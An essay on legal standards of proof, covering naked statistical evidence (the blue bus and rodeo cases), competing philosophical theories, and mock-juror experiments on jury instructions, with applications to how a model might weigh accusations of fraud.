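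*Addington* shows that courts also consider whether a standard of proof can be met. Frank Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. Burger, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, held that a preponderance of the evidence was too low a standard, since everybody behaves oddly at times and a jury might commit someone over a few isolated incidents. He required clear and convincing evidence, but not proof beyond a reasonable doubt, for two reasons. The two possible errors are closer in seriousness than in a criminal trial, because a seriously ill person who goes without treatment suffers too, and doctors and relatives can later correct a mistaken commitment. Psychiatric diagnosis is also so uncertain that the state might never be able to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. In 1983 the Supreme Court accepted a preponderance for committing people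 whom a criminal court had acquitted by reason of insanity, partly because there was less danger of confining someone for harmless eccentricity.

The formula doesn't account for Burger's second reason, because it gives the same threshold whether or not anyone can meet it. It would be risky for a model to apply his reasoning on its own initiative. Intent to defraud is also hard to prove, and an assistant that lowered its standard for that reason would accuse people more readily in the cases where it had the weakest evidence.

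Judges have been reluctant to say what reasonable doubt means. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Victor v. Nebraska* (1994), two men sentenced to death challenged the definitions their juries had heard. The justices upheld both instructions, reading each as a whole. They held that the Constitution neither requires nor forbids judges to define reasonable doubt, and that it prescribes no set wording.

Courts are less receptive to expressing standards of proof as numbers. At Joseph McCullough's criminal trial in Nevada, the judge gave prospective jurors a scale from zero to ten. He put the evidence needed to send a case to trial at about one, the civil standard at just over five, and reasonable doubt at about "seven and a half". The Nevada Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *McCullough v. State* (1983). It called reasonable doubt "inherently qualitative" and said that trying to quantify it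 would probably confuse jurors and might lower the prosecution's burden.

The second worry was justified in this case. A threshold of 75% treats a false conviction as only three times as bad as a false acquittal, a lower ratio than even Adams's. But words can lower the burden too. The Nevada Supreme Court's *Collins v. State* (1995) reversed another set of convictions after a judge described reasonable doubt as "a little stronger than preponderance of the evidence". Nevada judges may give juries only the definition in the state's statute, *NRS 175.211*, which includes the phrase "an abiding conviction of the truth of the charge".

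Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) point out that courts refuse to define "reasonable doubt" but readily endorse precise ratios like Blackstone's. They also report that studies of mock jurors and judges find wide disagreement about what the term means, so one defendant may go to prison and another go free on much the same facts. This is a good argument for giving a model a numerical threshold, since its designers are free to set one and can check whether the model follows it. But the threshold is of little use if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated. If an assistant is right only 70% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, its accusations at that level would pass Blackstone's threshold even though three in ten would be against innocent people.

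### High probability without proof

At about one in the morning on 6 February 1941, Betty Smith was driving through Winthrop, Massachusetts, when a bus came towards her at speed. She swerved and hit a parked car. She could not say whose bus it was, but only one company was licensed to run a route on that street, and its timetable had buses at 12:45 and 1:15. Guerra-Pujol (2015), in *Visualizing Probabilistic Proof*, recounts that the trial judge ruled against her without letting the jury decide. The state's highest court agreed in *Smith v. Rapid Transit*. It accepted that "the mathematical chances somewhat favor" her claim but held that this was not enough, because the bus could have been private or chartered.

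The legal scholar Laurence Tribe turned the case into a thought experiment in 1971. In a common version, a bus injures a woman on a road where the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses, and there is no other evidence of whose bus it was. If the civil standard means a probability above 50%, she should easily win against the company. Yet many people think she has not proved her claim, a reluctance that the psychologist Gary Wells later studied in experiments. A proportion offered as proof about one person or event, with no evidence specific to that person or event, is usually called naked statistical evidence.

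In the odds formula, the company's share of the traffic gives starting odds of 4 to 1. The case is unusual because nothing from the accident itself supplies a likelihood ratio. Guerra-Pujol restates the court's ruling as a rule that starting odds alone can never satisfy the standard. The auditing assistant would face the same question if all it knew about the supplier was that 80% of suppliers in its category had turned out to be fraudulent.

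The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen devised a second example in 1977, and Ross gives a version of it. A rodeo has 1,000 people in the seats, but only 300 paid. The organisers sue John, who was in the seats. They issued no tickets, so he cannot be expected to produce one. The probability that he sneaked in is 70%. If that is enough to win against John, it is enough to win against everyone there, including the 300 who paid.

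The cost formula leads to this result because, with equal costs, finding against all 1,000 people makes 300 mistakes, while finding for all of them makes 700. A higher threshold would not remove the difficulty. Urbaniak (2017), in *Reconciling Bayesian Epistemology and Narration-based Approaches to Judiciary Fact-finding*, supposes that 999 out of 1,000 football fans avoid paying, which makes the probability against a random fan 99.9%. With only one paying fan in a large enough crowd, the probability would exceed any threshold short of certainty.

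In the conjunction problem, by contrast, a claim can meet the legal standard while being probably false. A civil claim usually has several elements, and each has to be more likely true than not. If two independent elements each have a 70% probability of being true, the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. A jury that considers each element separately will find for the claimant, although her case as a whole is slightly more likely to be false than true. With five such elements, the number in the common-law definition of fraud, the probability falls to 17%.

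This calculation depends heavily on whether the claims are independent. The probability that two 70% claims are both true can be anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how they are related. The elements of fraud are related, because nobody can know that a statement is false unless it is false. So the 17% figure probably exaggerates the problem for fraud, but the problem remains whenever the elements can fail separately.

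Combining plausible claims is a problem even without numerical probabilities. Billington (2026), in *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic*, considers a lottery that picks one number from 1, 2 and 3. It is plausible that the number isn't 1, and plausible that it isn't 2. Together these claims imply that it is 3, which is unlikely. Billington concludes that a sound logic must not automatically treat two plausible claims as plausible together, though it may combine a plausible claim with an established fact. A model would have to record which statements are facts and which are only plausible, and reassess the whole accusation at the end.

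### Missing evidence and missing links

Cohen replies to the bus case that even a high probability can rest on very little evidence, and the amount of evidence behind a probability is often called its weight. The 80% in the bus case comes from one fact about traffic, and a single garage record could overturn it. An 80% probability that had survived checks of the route logs, the damage to the buses and the drivers' accounts would be much harder to overturn. Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, illustrates the concern with a murder case in which the accused had a motive, made threats and bought a weapon. All the evidence points the same way, but nobody has found a body, so the victim may be alive.

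This view fits the way good investigators work, and Urbaniak has turned part of it into a test. Evidence is missing from a story if, given that story and everything already in the file, one would strongly expect the file to contain some further item. His example is a drunk-driving case without a breath test. But the bus case is defined so that no more evidence exists. If the company's records burned years ago, the file is as complete as it will ever be, and the only evidence is still the 80%. Weight gives a reason to look for more evidence, but it does not settle what to decide when there is none to find.

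Lazic suggests that a probabilist can discount a likelihood ratio for incompleteness by raising it to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, a ratio of 10,000 becomes 100. He admits that the power may be hard to choose. The bus case also has no likelihood ratio to discount, because the 80% is in the starting odds. Under Cohen's approach, a model should first ask for the route logs and garage records. If nobody can supply them, it should explain why they are missing before ruling that the claim is not proved.

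Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that the bus case lacks a causal link between the evidence and the accident. If a witness accurately reports seeing a blue bus hit the pedestrian, she says so because a blue bus hit the pedestrian. The Blue Bus Company's share of the traffic has no such connection to the accident, since it would have been 80% even if the accident had never happened. This explains why a court might accept a witness who is right 80% of the time but refuse to rely on an 80% share of the traffic.

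However, the jurors cannot observe the causal link. A mistaken witness sounds much like an accurate one, so the jurors still have to judge the probability that the accident produced her report in the right way. Guerra-Pujol makes a related argument against the Massachusetts court. If the court was right to object that another company's bus might have been there, a similar objection would apply to an eyewitness, since she may have misread the name in the dark.

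Ross describes a harder case for anyone who distrusts statistics. The blue company runs 75% of the buses on a road and the red company 25%. A bus in an accident left tyre marks of a brand found on 90% of blue buses and 5% of red ones. It also lost a hubcap of a brand found on 96% of blue buses and 2% of red ones. If the two clues are independent, the odds are 3 × 18 × 48, or 2,592 to 1, in favour of a blue bus. This evidence is all statistical, yet it seems reasonable to hold the blue company responsible. Thomson's theory can perhaps allow this, because the accident caused the bus to leave the marks and lose the hubcap. But those traces point to the blue company only because of the figures on tyres and hubcaps, so the theory cannot reject evidence just for being statistical.

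On Thomson's view, a model would have to separate evidence that the accident produced from evidence that would have existed without it. It would answer "not proved" if the only evidence was the market share, but it could find against the company if the file contained the tyre marks and the hubcap.

### Evidence that would have been different

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) focus on sensitivity, a concept they borrow from the theory of knowledge. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. If a red bus had hit the pedestrian, a witness with a clear view would probably not have reported a blue one, but the 80% figure would have been the same.

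They also give a practical reason for courts to care about this. If the proportion of gatecrashers at a rodeo is enough to make a spectator liable, paying at the gate will not protect him, so the law gives him no reason to be honest. Evidence that depends on what he does would give him a reason. Ross doubts that bus companies plan their conduct around such rare cases, but the argument seems stronger for a system that judges thousands of people by the same proportion, because those people would soon learn that their own conduct made no difference.

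The main difficulty is that a false belief can never be sensitive. Suppose the police investigate impeccably and the defence lawyer fights hard, but several honest witnesses are all wrong and the jury convicts an innocent person. The jury acted reasonably on the evidence, but its belief was not sensitive. Ross raises the same objection to two similar proposals, which require that the verdict could not easily have been false or that the jury knows the defendant is guilty. Defenders can reply that the test applies to methods rather than single verdicts, but they then have to say which cases use the same method, which philosophers have found very difficult.

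A test of models can make the idea concrete. The tester writes one file for a world in which a blue bus caused the accident and another for a world in which a red bus did, changing only what would really have been different. In the witness case, this produces a matched pair, two files that differ only in the colour the witness reports. In the market-share case, the two files are identical. A model should give both the same verdict, so a finding against the blue company cannot depend on whether a blue bus was there. Sensitivity would require the model to identify this problem and decline to make the finding.

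### What would need explaining

The philosopher Martin Smith proposes a standard, normic support, that avoids the problem of reasonable but false verdicts. Evidence gives a claim normic support if, given that evidence, the claim's being false would need a special explanation. If a witness says she saw the defendant take the money and he didn't, there must be some explanation, such as a lie or a lookalike. But if the only evidence that a bus belonged to a company is that the company runs four in five buses on that road, no special explanation is needed if the bus turns out to be another company's. A claim can have normic support and still be false, so a jury misled by honest witnesses still had normic support for its verdict.

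Ross objects that what needs explaining depends on how much one knows. A psychologist who studies eyewitnesses is not surprised when one of them is wrong under stress, and may even know roughly how often it happens. As this knowledge spreads, more testimony comes to resemble the market-share evidence. The objection is a particular problem for language models, because their training text includes much research on how witnesses fail. A model that applied the theory with all that knowledge might classify hardly any testimony as proof.

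DNA evidence raises another difficulty for Smith's theory. In a cold-hit case, the only evidence may be a DNA match between the suspect and an old sample. Suppose the chance that an unrelated person would match is one in ten million. A coincidental match would need no explanation beyond bad luck, so the theory appears to rule out the match as sufficient proof, even though it is stronger evidence than most eyewitness testimony.

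That evidence is easy to overstate, though, because one in ten million is the probability that someone who didn't leave the sample would match it, not the probability that the suspect is innocent. If any of 20 million people could have left the sample and nothing else singles out the suspect, the starting odds that the suspect left it are about 1 to 20 million. A likelihood ratio of 10 million raises those odds to about 1 to 2, a probability of about one in three. A model needs to make this distinction whichever theory of proof it follows.

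To meet Smith's requirement, a model would have to state what would be left unexplained if its finding were false. In the bus case nothing would be, so the model should withhold the finding. The same is true of a shared surname in the invoice file. But if the supplier's payments went into the employee's own bank account, an honest arrangement would require an explanation.

### Comparing whole stories

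Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue that jurors compare the explanations the two sides offer and judge which accounts better for the evidence, rather than estimating a probability for each element. Under this theory, called relative plausibility, the standard of proof determines how much better that explanation must be. The theory describes how trials run, with each side telling a story and attacking the other's. It also seems to avoid the conjunction problem, because jurors weigh whole stories instead of multiplying the probabilities of the elements.

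As Urbaniak explains, the theory rejects the organisers' case against John, the alleged gatecrasher, because they can quote a proportion but have no story of how he got in. One could still object that "he sneaked in" is a story, and a more plausible one than "he paid". Answering this objection requires an account of what makes a story good enough, but Allen treats plausibility as a basic term that needs no definition.

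Marcello Di Bello has tried to be more specific by proposing four conditions, which Urbaniak sets out. The evidence must support the accusing story and be as complete as one could reasonably expect. Further evidence should be unlikely to overturn the story, and the story has to answer the natural questions about what happened. Di Bello applies these conditions to a case in which film shows all but one of a group of prisoners killing someone, but doesn't show which prisoner stayed out of it. The accusation against any one prisoner is very probably true, but it leaves open what set off the attack and what he did in it. Urbaniak then expresses conditions of this sort in terms of probability, which suggests that the two approaches are less opposed than their supporters tend to think.

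Comparison has its own weakness, because the better of two stories may still be a poor one. Suppose the prosecution's story has a probability of 30% and the defence's 10%, and the remaining 60% belongs to innocent explanations that nobody has thought of. The prosecution's story is three times as likely as the defence's, but it is still probably false. A defendant who offers no story is in an even worse position, although the burden of proof means that he need not offer one. Under *Villaroman*, a reasonable doubt can rest on a gap in the evidence, and a theory of proof has to allow for that.

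Given the bus file, a model following Allen and Pardo would write out the claimant's story and the company's, then list what each explains and leaves open. It would find that neither explains anything about this particular accident. It should also allow for explanations that nobody has offered, and it should not count the company's silence against the company.

### In defence of probability

Lazic argues that Allen and Pardo's account does not really conflict with probability. He borrows the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the task a system performs and the procedure it uses to perform it. A program that turns 5, 6, 1, 8, 3 into 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 is sorting numbers, whichever sorting procedure it runs. In his view, relative plausibility describes the task of a trial, which is to compare explanations, and probability theory supplies a procedure for doing it. He relies on the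 physicist Richard Cox's result that if degrees of plausibility are numbers that meet certain consistency requirements, they can be rescaled to obey the laws of probability. The ratio between the rescaled plausibilities of two explanations is then the odds between them.

The argument answers some familiar objections to probability, such as the objection that jurors consider evidence as a whole. A single likelihood ratio can cover several items of evidence at once. It can therefore reflect cases where the items are stronger together, as when two witnesses who independently tell the same strange story are more convincing than their separate ratios would suggest.

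It does not solve the conjunction problem, though Lazic believes it does. He converts each 70% into odds of 0.7 to 0.3 and multiplies them to get 5.4 to 1 in the claimant's favour. But that is the ratio of the chance that both elements are true, 49%, to the chance that both are false, 9%. It leaves out the 42% chance that exactly one is true, in which case the claimant should also lose. The correct odds are 49 to 51, slightly against her. Lazic also replies that the law requires only that each element meet the standard, and that this is a choice of policy. That describes the rule fairly, but it means accepting that courts will sometimes hold people liable on claims that are probably false.

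His equation also has the problem shown by the 30% and 10% stories, because it compares the prosecution's story with one defence story rather than with every way the accused could be innocent. He says the defence must put forward a substantive alternative rather than just assert "not guilty", which is hard to reconcile with the burden of proof. Cox's result that odds can represent plausibility also doesn't settle whether high odds are enough for proof, so someone can accept the result and still refuse to find against the Blue Bus Company.

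A bolder probabilist would hold the company liable on the statistics alone, and Ross defends this for some civil cases. He imagines a road where the Monopoly Bus Company runs the only regular service and only one bus in 10,000 belongs to a private individual. A bus injures a pedestrian, who can no longer work, and no witness can identify the bus. Ross would make the company pay without reluctance. Refusing to rely on the statistics would also harm someone, because the pedestrian would get nothing.

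British courts faced a similar choice in real cases where many workers fell fatally ill after several employers in turn had negligently exposed them to asbestos, and nobody could show whose fibres had caused the disease. The courts allowed statistical evidence to establish liability. Ross argues that it was reasonable to divide responsibility among the employers, even though only some may have done the damage, because all of them had been careless in similar ways.

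That reasoning does not carry over easily to the ordinary bus case. If courts always find against the company with 80% of the buses, it will pay for every accident involving an unidentified bus while causing only about 80% of them, and its rival will pay for none. Dividing the damages by market share would be fairer, but a verdict that names one company cannot do this. The argument is weaker still for accusations against people. Some philosophers hold that judging someone by the record of a group fails to treat that person as an individual, which is also a common complaint about racial profiling. Ross points out that a large company has little claim to this kind of respect, but the employee in the invoice file has a strong one.

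A probabilist would have a model report the 80%, explain that it comes entirely from the company's share of the traffic, and find for the injured person if the standard is preponderance of the evidence. Under most of the other theories, the model should answer "not proved" on the same evidence. Anyone who includes such a case in a test has to state in advance whether a proportion alone can meet the standard, or the test will mark a defensible answer as a mistake.

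## Experiments on jurors and jury instructions

Philosophers disagree about whether a bus company's 80% share of the traffic can prove a case against it. Psychologists have studied how ordinary people decide such cases, and whether a judge's instructions change their verdicts. They mostly use mock jurors, who read, hear or watch a case and give a verdict that affects nobody. The experimenter randomly assigns people to different versions of the case, so any difference in verdicts that is too large to be due to chance must come from the differences between the versions.

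### Reluctance to rely on inference

In 1992 Gary Wells gave people versions of the bus case in which the evidence against the company was equally strong. In one, the company ran 80% of the buses on the road. In another, a witness whose reports were right 80% of the time identified the bus. People thought the company's bus was about equally likely to be responsible in both versions, but far fewer held the company liable on the traffic figures alone. Wells suggested that people want evidence that depends on the fact in dispute, which is close to the idea of sensitivity that Enoch, Spectre and Fisher published twenty years later.

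Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999) tested further versions of the bus case and proposed a different explanation, that people are reluctant to find a defendant liable when they can easily imagine it not being responsible. When the only evidence is the defendant's share of traffic, it is easy to imagine that one of the other buses was responsible, whereas doubting a witness's account also requires imagining that she made a mistake.

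According to Heller, in *The cognitive psychology of circumstantial evidence*, jurors routinely undervalue DNA and fingerprints and overvalue eyewitnesses and confessions, although records of false convictions suggest that DNA and fingerprints are normally more reliable. In four experiments reported in *Seeing is Believing*, Zamir, Ritov and Teichman (2014) controlled for the known explanations for this reluctance to rely on indirect evidence: the statistical nature of the evidence, how probable people thought liability was, and how easily the evidence ruled out a rival account. People were still less willing to impose liability based on indirect evidence than on direct evidence, a tendency the researchers call an anti-inference bias.

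An example may help show what is left once all of that is equal. Suppose a toll road records when each car enters and leaves. A car that covers 60 miles in 40 minutes has averaged 90 miles an hour, so it must have broken a limit of 70 at some point. This conclusion doesn't depend on what proportion of other drivers speed, and if the clocks are right, there is no innocent explanation. But somebody still has to infer the speeding, so the bias would make people less willing to fine this driver than one whose speed an equally accurate device had measured directly.

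In seven more experiments, reported in *New Evidence About Circumstantial Evidence*, Zamir, Harlev and Ritov (2016) found that the bias was considerably weaker when people were granting a benefit instead of imposing liability. Harsher penalties did not strengthen it, and simple attempts to correct it failed. The researchers concluded that it mainly reflects a conscious view about what is fair. Legal training does not seem to remove it. In *Biases in legal decision-making*, Teichman, Zamir and Ritov (2023) found that it affected laypeople, law students, prosecutors and defence lawyers similarly. By contrast, an irrelevant number mentioned beforehand swayed the laypeople and students but not the practising lawyers.

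Baron Alderson warned in 1838 that jurors would go too quickly from suspicious circumstances to guilt, but these experiments find that people tend to resist circumstantial evidence when they recognise it as such. Cromwell's worry that jurors fill in blanks without noticing is less affected by this finding. Someone who distrusts a fingerprint may still assume that two people with the same surname are related. Tenney, Cleary and Spellman, in *Unpacking the doubt in 'beyond a reasonable doubt'*, found that plausible alternative stories increase not-guilty verdicts, which suggests that jurors do not always think of the alternatives themselves. An instruction to look for a specific innocent explanation could therefore be useful even if a general warning about circumstantial evidence is not.

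### Whether jurors understand the judge

Burger complained in 1979 that nobody had studied what jurors understood about the standards of proof. That same year, Robert and Veda Charrow published a study of standard jury instructions, which The Jury Expert (2015), a magazine on trial research, describes as the first psycholinguistic study of the subject. They played 14 of California's civil instructions to 35 people called for jury service and asked them to explain each one in their own words. The explanations left out much of the content. Grammar, especially multiple negatives and abstract nouns, caused more of the trouble than legal ideas did. People understood more when the Charrows rewrote the instructions.

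One old instruction, quoted in Randall (2019), warned jurors that "innocent misrecollection is not uncommon". *Tackling Legalese* (2014) gives the plain version that California adopted in 2003, "People often forget things or make mistakes in what they remember." The new sentence is easier to follow, but short words don't make the law itself familiar to jurors. *Improving the Ability of Jurors to Comprehend and Apply Criminal Jury Instructions* (1982) attributes misunderstanding to syntax, the way judges present instructions, and laypeople's lack of legal vocabulary. Korompai, in *Illustrations and other possible contributors to clarity in jury instructions*, concludes that plain language alone has not improved comprehension much.

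Asking jurors whether they understood their instructions is a poor test of whether they did. *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* (Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson, 2015) cites a review by Devine, which found that jurors who do badly on comprehension tests typically report no difficulty. The paper also cites a meta-analysis by Nietzel, McCarthy and Kerr, in which the average correlation between receiving an instruction and behaving differently was only 0.07 across 150 results. That would account for about half of one per cent of the variation in what jurors do. A few instructions could still work well despite the low average, and some of the best candidates concern the standard of proof.

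### Words and numbers for the standard of proof

Kagehiro and Stanton (1985) gave mock jurors in civil cases one of the three American standards of proof, defined in legal wording, as a probability, or both. The probabilities were 51% for a preponderance of the evidence, 71% for clear and convincing evidence and 91% for proof beyond a reasonable doubt. When the definition included a number, fewer jurors found for the claimant as the standard got stricter, as the law intends. Legal wording alone did not have that effect. Kagehiro's later review, *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, summarises this line of research.

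Other experiments support the same conclusion. When 223 jurors read about an arson case, they were as likely to find arson under the criminal standard as under the civil one. In *Determinations of mental retardation*, 139 students read a transcript and decided whether a defendant had an intellectual disability. Their answers depended on both the standard and whether it was defined numerically. The Nevada Supreme Court rejected a numerical scale in *McCullough* partly because it expected numbers to confuse jurors, but in these experiments definitions without numbers failed to convey the standards.

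Stating the standard of proof as a number helps less when the evidence is itself a bare probability. McKinlay (2017), in *Adding a numerical description to civil standard of proof jury instructions*, gave 67 law students a civil case in which statistical evidence put the likelihood of liability at 70%, 51% or 50.01%. Some of them also learned that "more probable than not" meant 51%, but the students still had trouble assigning liability correctly. Lariviere (2015), in *Mock jurors made mistakes assigning liability*, found a similar result when both the standard and the evidence were precise, and concluded that the jurors had set the standard aside. This is unsurprising given Wells's finding, since people who think a proportion is the wrong kind of evidence will not change their minds because a judge tells them what number it has to reach.

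American judges mostly have to convey reasonable doubt in words, and Dhami and colleagues report that people translate these words into very different probabilities. Horowitz and Kirkpatrick (1996) tested several definitions on mock juries that heard either a strong or a weak prosecution case. The phrase "firmly convinced", which the Ninth Circuit uses, produced the strictest standard and the verdicts that best matched the strength of the evidence. Lundrigan (2017) compared each of two wordings with giving no definition. Telling people they had to be "sure" made their numerical interpretations of the standard more alike, and "firmly convinced" made them feel they understood it better.

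Ralston, Aimone and colleagues (2022), in *An Experimental Exploration of Reasonable Doubt*, found no such differences when they measured how much evidence people required before convicting. One group was given Wisconsin's definition of reasonable doubt, another West Virginia's very different one, and a third no definition. People in all three groups apparently kept the idea of reasonable doubt they already had. Buisman (2024), in *Definite Convictions*, argues from psychological research that leaving the phrase undefined, as the federal appeals court in Chicago requires, fails to protect defendants from uncertain convictions. If Ralston and colleagues are right, though, adding a definition would often make little difference.

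Some jury instructions do more harm than leaving reasonable doubt undefined. Many American judges define reasonable doubt and then tell jurors to search for the truth. Cicchini (2016), a defence lawyer, and the psychologist Lawrence White tested the effect of this on 298 mock jurors recruited online. All read the same case, in which a 15-year-old accused a man of touching her and he denied it. One group received Wisconsin's definition of reasonable doubt, which ends with the duty to give the defendant the benefit of every such doubt. A second group read the same text plus fourteen words telling them "not to search for doubt" but to search for the truth. A third group was told to search for the truth, with no explanation of reasonable doubt.

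| Instruction | Guilty verdicts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasonable doubt | 16 of 100 | 16% |
| Reasonable doubt, then search for the truth | 29 of 100 | 29% |
| Search for the truth only | 29 of 98 | 30% |

Adding fourteen words about searching for the truth was enough to cancel the effect of the whole definition. Cicchini and White, in *Testing the Impact of Criminal Jury Instructions on Verdicts*, repeated the comparison with 248 people, a new case involving two adults, more evidence of guilt and a shorter definition. Under the plain definition 22.6% convicted, compared with 33.1% when the search for truth was added. This second difference is statistically significant by the usual test only because they counted only differences in the direction they had predicted. But across the two experiments, 44 of 224 people convicted under the plain definition and 70 of 224 with the added words,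 a difference that is very unlikely to be chance.

They also asked the jurors in the second experiment what the instruction had meant. Among those told to search for the truth, 28% thought they could convict despite a reasonable doubt, compared with 15% of the others. Jurors who believed this convicted 54% of the time, and the rest 21%. Cicchini and White conclude that the extra words cause the misunderstanding, which in turn causes the convictions. The second step is less certain because the jurors answered after giving their verdicts, so some may have chosen whichever reading justified their verdict. The wrong answer also repeated the phrase "search for the truth", which only one group had seen before.

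In *State v. Trammell* (2019), the Wisconsin Supreme Court kept the instruction even though the defendant relied on these experiments. Colorado has since run into a related problem with its revised instruction, which refers to a "real possibility" that the defendant is not guilty. *The effect of jury instructions on verdict thresholds and guilt perception* reports an experiment in which 896 people gave verdicts under one of five instructions. Adding the "real possibility" wording to an otherwise identical text made people more confident of guilt, and over a third of those asked to interpret the wording thought it put some burden of proof on the defence. The revised instruction also had the highest share of guilty verdicts, though the effect on confidence was the clearer result.

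These findings may mean that jurors hardly react to synonyms for being very sure, but do react to words that seem to change their task. An instruction to look for the truth sounds like an instruction to choose the likelier story, and a "real possibility" of innocence sounds like something the defence has to show.

### General scepticism and discrimination

A stricter standard of proof is supposed to reduce convictions in every kind of case, while a warning about unreliable evidence should reduce only those that rest on bad evidence. A fall in the overall conviction rate therefore does not show that such a warning has worked.

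In *State v. Henderson* (2011), the New Jersey Supreme Court called for better jury instructions in response to decades of research on mistaken eyewitnesses. The new instructions, released in July 2012, tell jurors that memory does not work like a video recording and that stress, distance and poor light affect it. They also explain that police can influence an identification, for example when an officer who knows which photograph shows the suspect unintentionally reveals it. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, predicted that the instructions would revolutionise how juries examine identifications.

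Papailiou and colleagues tested the New Jersey text on 335 people who watched a video of about 35 minutes showing a trial for robbery and murder. The case depended on one witness, who had picked the defendant out of a set of photographs. In the strong version of the identification, the officer did not know who the suspect was, told the witness that the culprit might not be among the photographs, and showed eight of them. In the weak version, the officer knew who the suspect was, gave no such caution, asked leading questions, showed only five photographs and immediately confirmed the witness's choice. The judge read either the New Jersey text or a short instruction based on Florida's.

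The hit rate, which is the share of guilty verdicts when the identification was strong, was 26% under the short instruction and 12% under New Jersey's. The false-alarm rate, which is the share when the identification was weak, was 23% and 9%. The new instruction cut convictions by more than half, but by the same 14 percentage points whether the police had done everything right or almost everything wrong. The jurors had become more sceptical in general without getting better at discrimination, that is, at telling strong evidence from weak.

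Papailiou and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that help show the difference. Greene tested the *Telfaire* instruction, an older and shorter warning. Pawlenko and colleagues gave 293 students either a standard instruction or 24 slides on how to assess the police interview, the identification procedure and the witness's view of the crime.

| Experiment | What jurors received | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
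| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papailiou | Short instruction | 26% | 23% | 0.1 |
| Papailiou | New Jersey instruction | 12% | 9% | 0.2 |
| Greene | No warning | 41% | 3% | 1.7 |
| Greene | *Telfaire* warning | 7% | 3% | 0.4 |
| Pawlenko | Standard instructions | about 30% | about 30% | 0 |
| Pawlenko | Slides | 55% | 16% | 1.1 |

The last column, calculated here from the two rates, is a standard measure of discrimination, pronounced "d prime":

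d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A d′ of zero means people convict equally often on strong and weak evidence. Subtracting one conviction rate from the other can mislead, because the gap narrows as both rates approach zero. Someone with a d′ of 1 might convict in 69% of strong cases and 31% of weak ones, a gap of 38 points. If the same person became much more cautious but no worse at judging evidence, the rates could fall to 16% and 2%, a gap of 14 points.

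Pawlenko's slides made jurors convict more often on strong evidence and less often on weak evidence. A change in general scepticism could not do both. In Greene's study, jurors were already rejecting the weak identification, so the warning could only make them reject the strong one too, which is nearly the worst possible result. Her rates are so close to zero that a few verdicts could change the d′ noticeably, but the fall from 41% to 7% in the strong case is hard to dismiss.

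The New Jersey experiment could have missed a modest improvement in discrimination, because only about 17 of the 163 people who heard the new instruction convicted. But *Henderson Instructions* describes a separate trial simulation with 468 adults that also found overall scepticism and no improvement in sensitivity to the quality of the identification. There the instructions changed what people thought of the identification, but those opinions did not carry over into their verdicts. Research on expert testimony shows a similar pattern. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* cites a review in which expert testimony made jurors more sceptical in 10 of 12 studies, but made them more sensitive to the eyewitness's circumstances in only two of the eight that could measure it.

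Whether general scepticism is bad depends on how bad each kind of error is. Alan Zegas, a defence lawyer in one of the cases behind the New Jersey instructions, told WGBH's *A Judge's Guidance Makes Jurors Suspicious of Any Eyewitness* (2016) that the finding was definitely good, because it is better to free a thousand guilty people than to convict an innocent one. Yokum called it an open question. Blackstone's ratio, which treats a false conviction as ten times as bad as a false acquittal, appears to support Zegas. With 100 guilty defendants facing strong identifications and 100 innocent ones facing weak identifications, the short instruction would produce 23 false convictions and 74 false acquittals, for a weighted total of 304. New Jersey's would produce 9 and 88, for a total of 178. But acquitting all 200 without hearing any evidence would bring the total down to 100. A jury or a model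 can therefore do well on this measure by ignoring the evidence, so discrimination needs its own score.

One possible reason the detailed and accurate lesson failed to help is that it often gives no thresholds, as Papailiou and colleagues mention. For instance, it warns about high stress without indicating how high. However, some of its advice is precise, such as the minimum of six photographs, and jurors did not use that either. The lesson may also have been too long, since the judge needed about 15 minutes to read it instead of five. Jurors may also have taken the judge's focus on eyewitness mistakes as a hint that this eyewitness was mistaken. Pawlenko's students saw their slides before the case and apart from it, so they had less reason to read them as a comment on the witness.

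If the hint is the problem, jurors are treating the warning itself as a cue. Papailiou and colleagues suggest that judges could leave out the parts of the warning on police procedure when the police followed good practice. That might well improve verdicts, but it would do so by having the judge assess the evidence for the jury.

### Telling jurors to forget something

Judges sometimes tell jurors to disregard a piece of evidence. An experiment on these instructions needs a comparison group that never hears the evidence, because jurors who obey should reach the same verdicts as that group. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 such tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and an instruction to ignore it did not eliminate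 the effect. Jurors were more likely to comply when the judge gave a reason.

Whether jurors disregard evidence also depends on why the judge excluded it. In experiments published in 1995, college students listened to a theft trial in which the judge admitted a damaging piece of evidence, excluded it, or excluded it and explained the legal basis. When the evidence was a previous conviction, the explanation backfired. Kassin and Sommers (1997) gave mock jurors an incriminating recording that the judge excluded either because it was barely audible or because the police had obtained it illegally. Jurors mostly disregarded the inaudible recording but continued to use the illegal one. They seem to have been trying to reach an accurate verdict, and an illegal recording is still informative. Jurors follow rules that exclude misleading evidence more readily than rules that exclude good evidence for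 some other purpose, because they agree with the first kind.

Jurors also find memorable evidence harder to put aside. In two experiments, Karam and Warner (2009), in *Jurors' Responses to Unusual Inadmissible Evidence*, found that jurors ignored inadmissible evidence if it was neutral but leaned towards conviction if it was unusual. Drawing attention to the evidence can make this worse. *Beyond Instructions to Disregard* examines how a lawyer's objection can backfire by showing jurors that the lawyer is worried about the testimony. A judge's instruction could give them the same hint.

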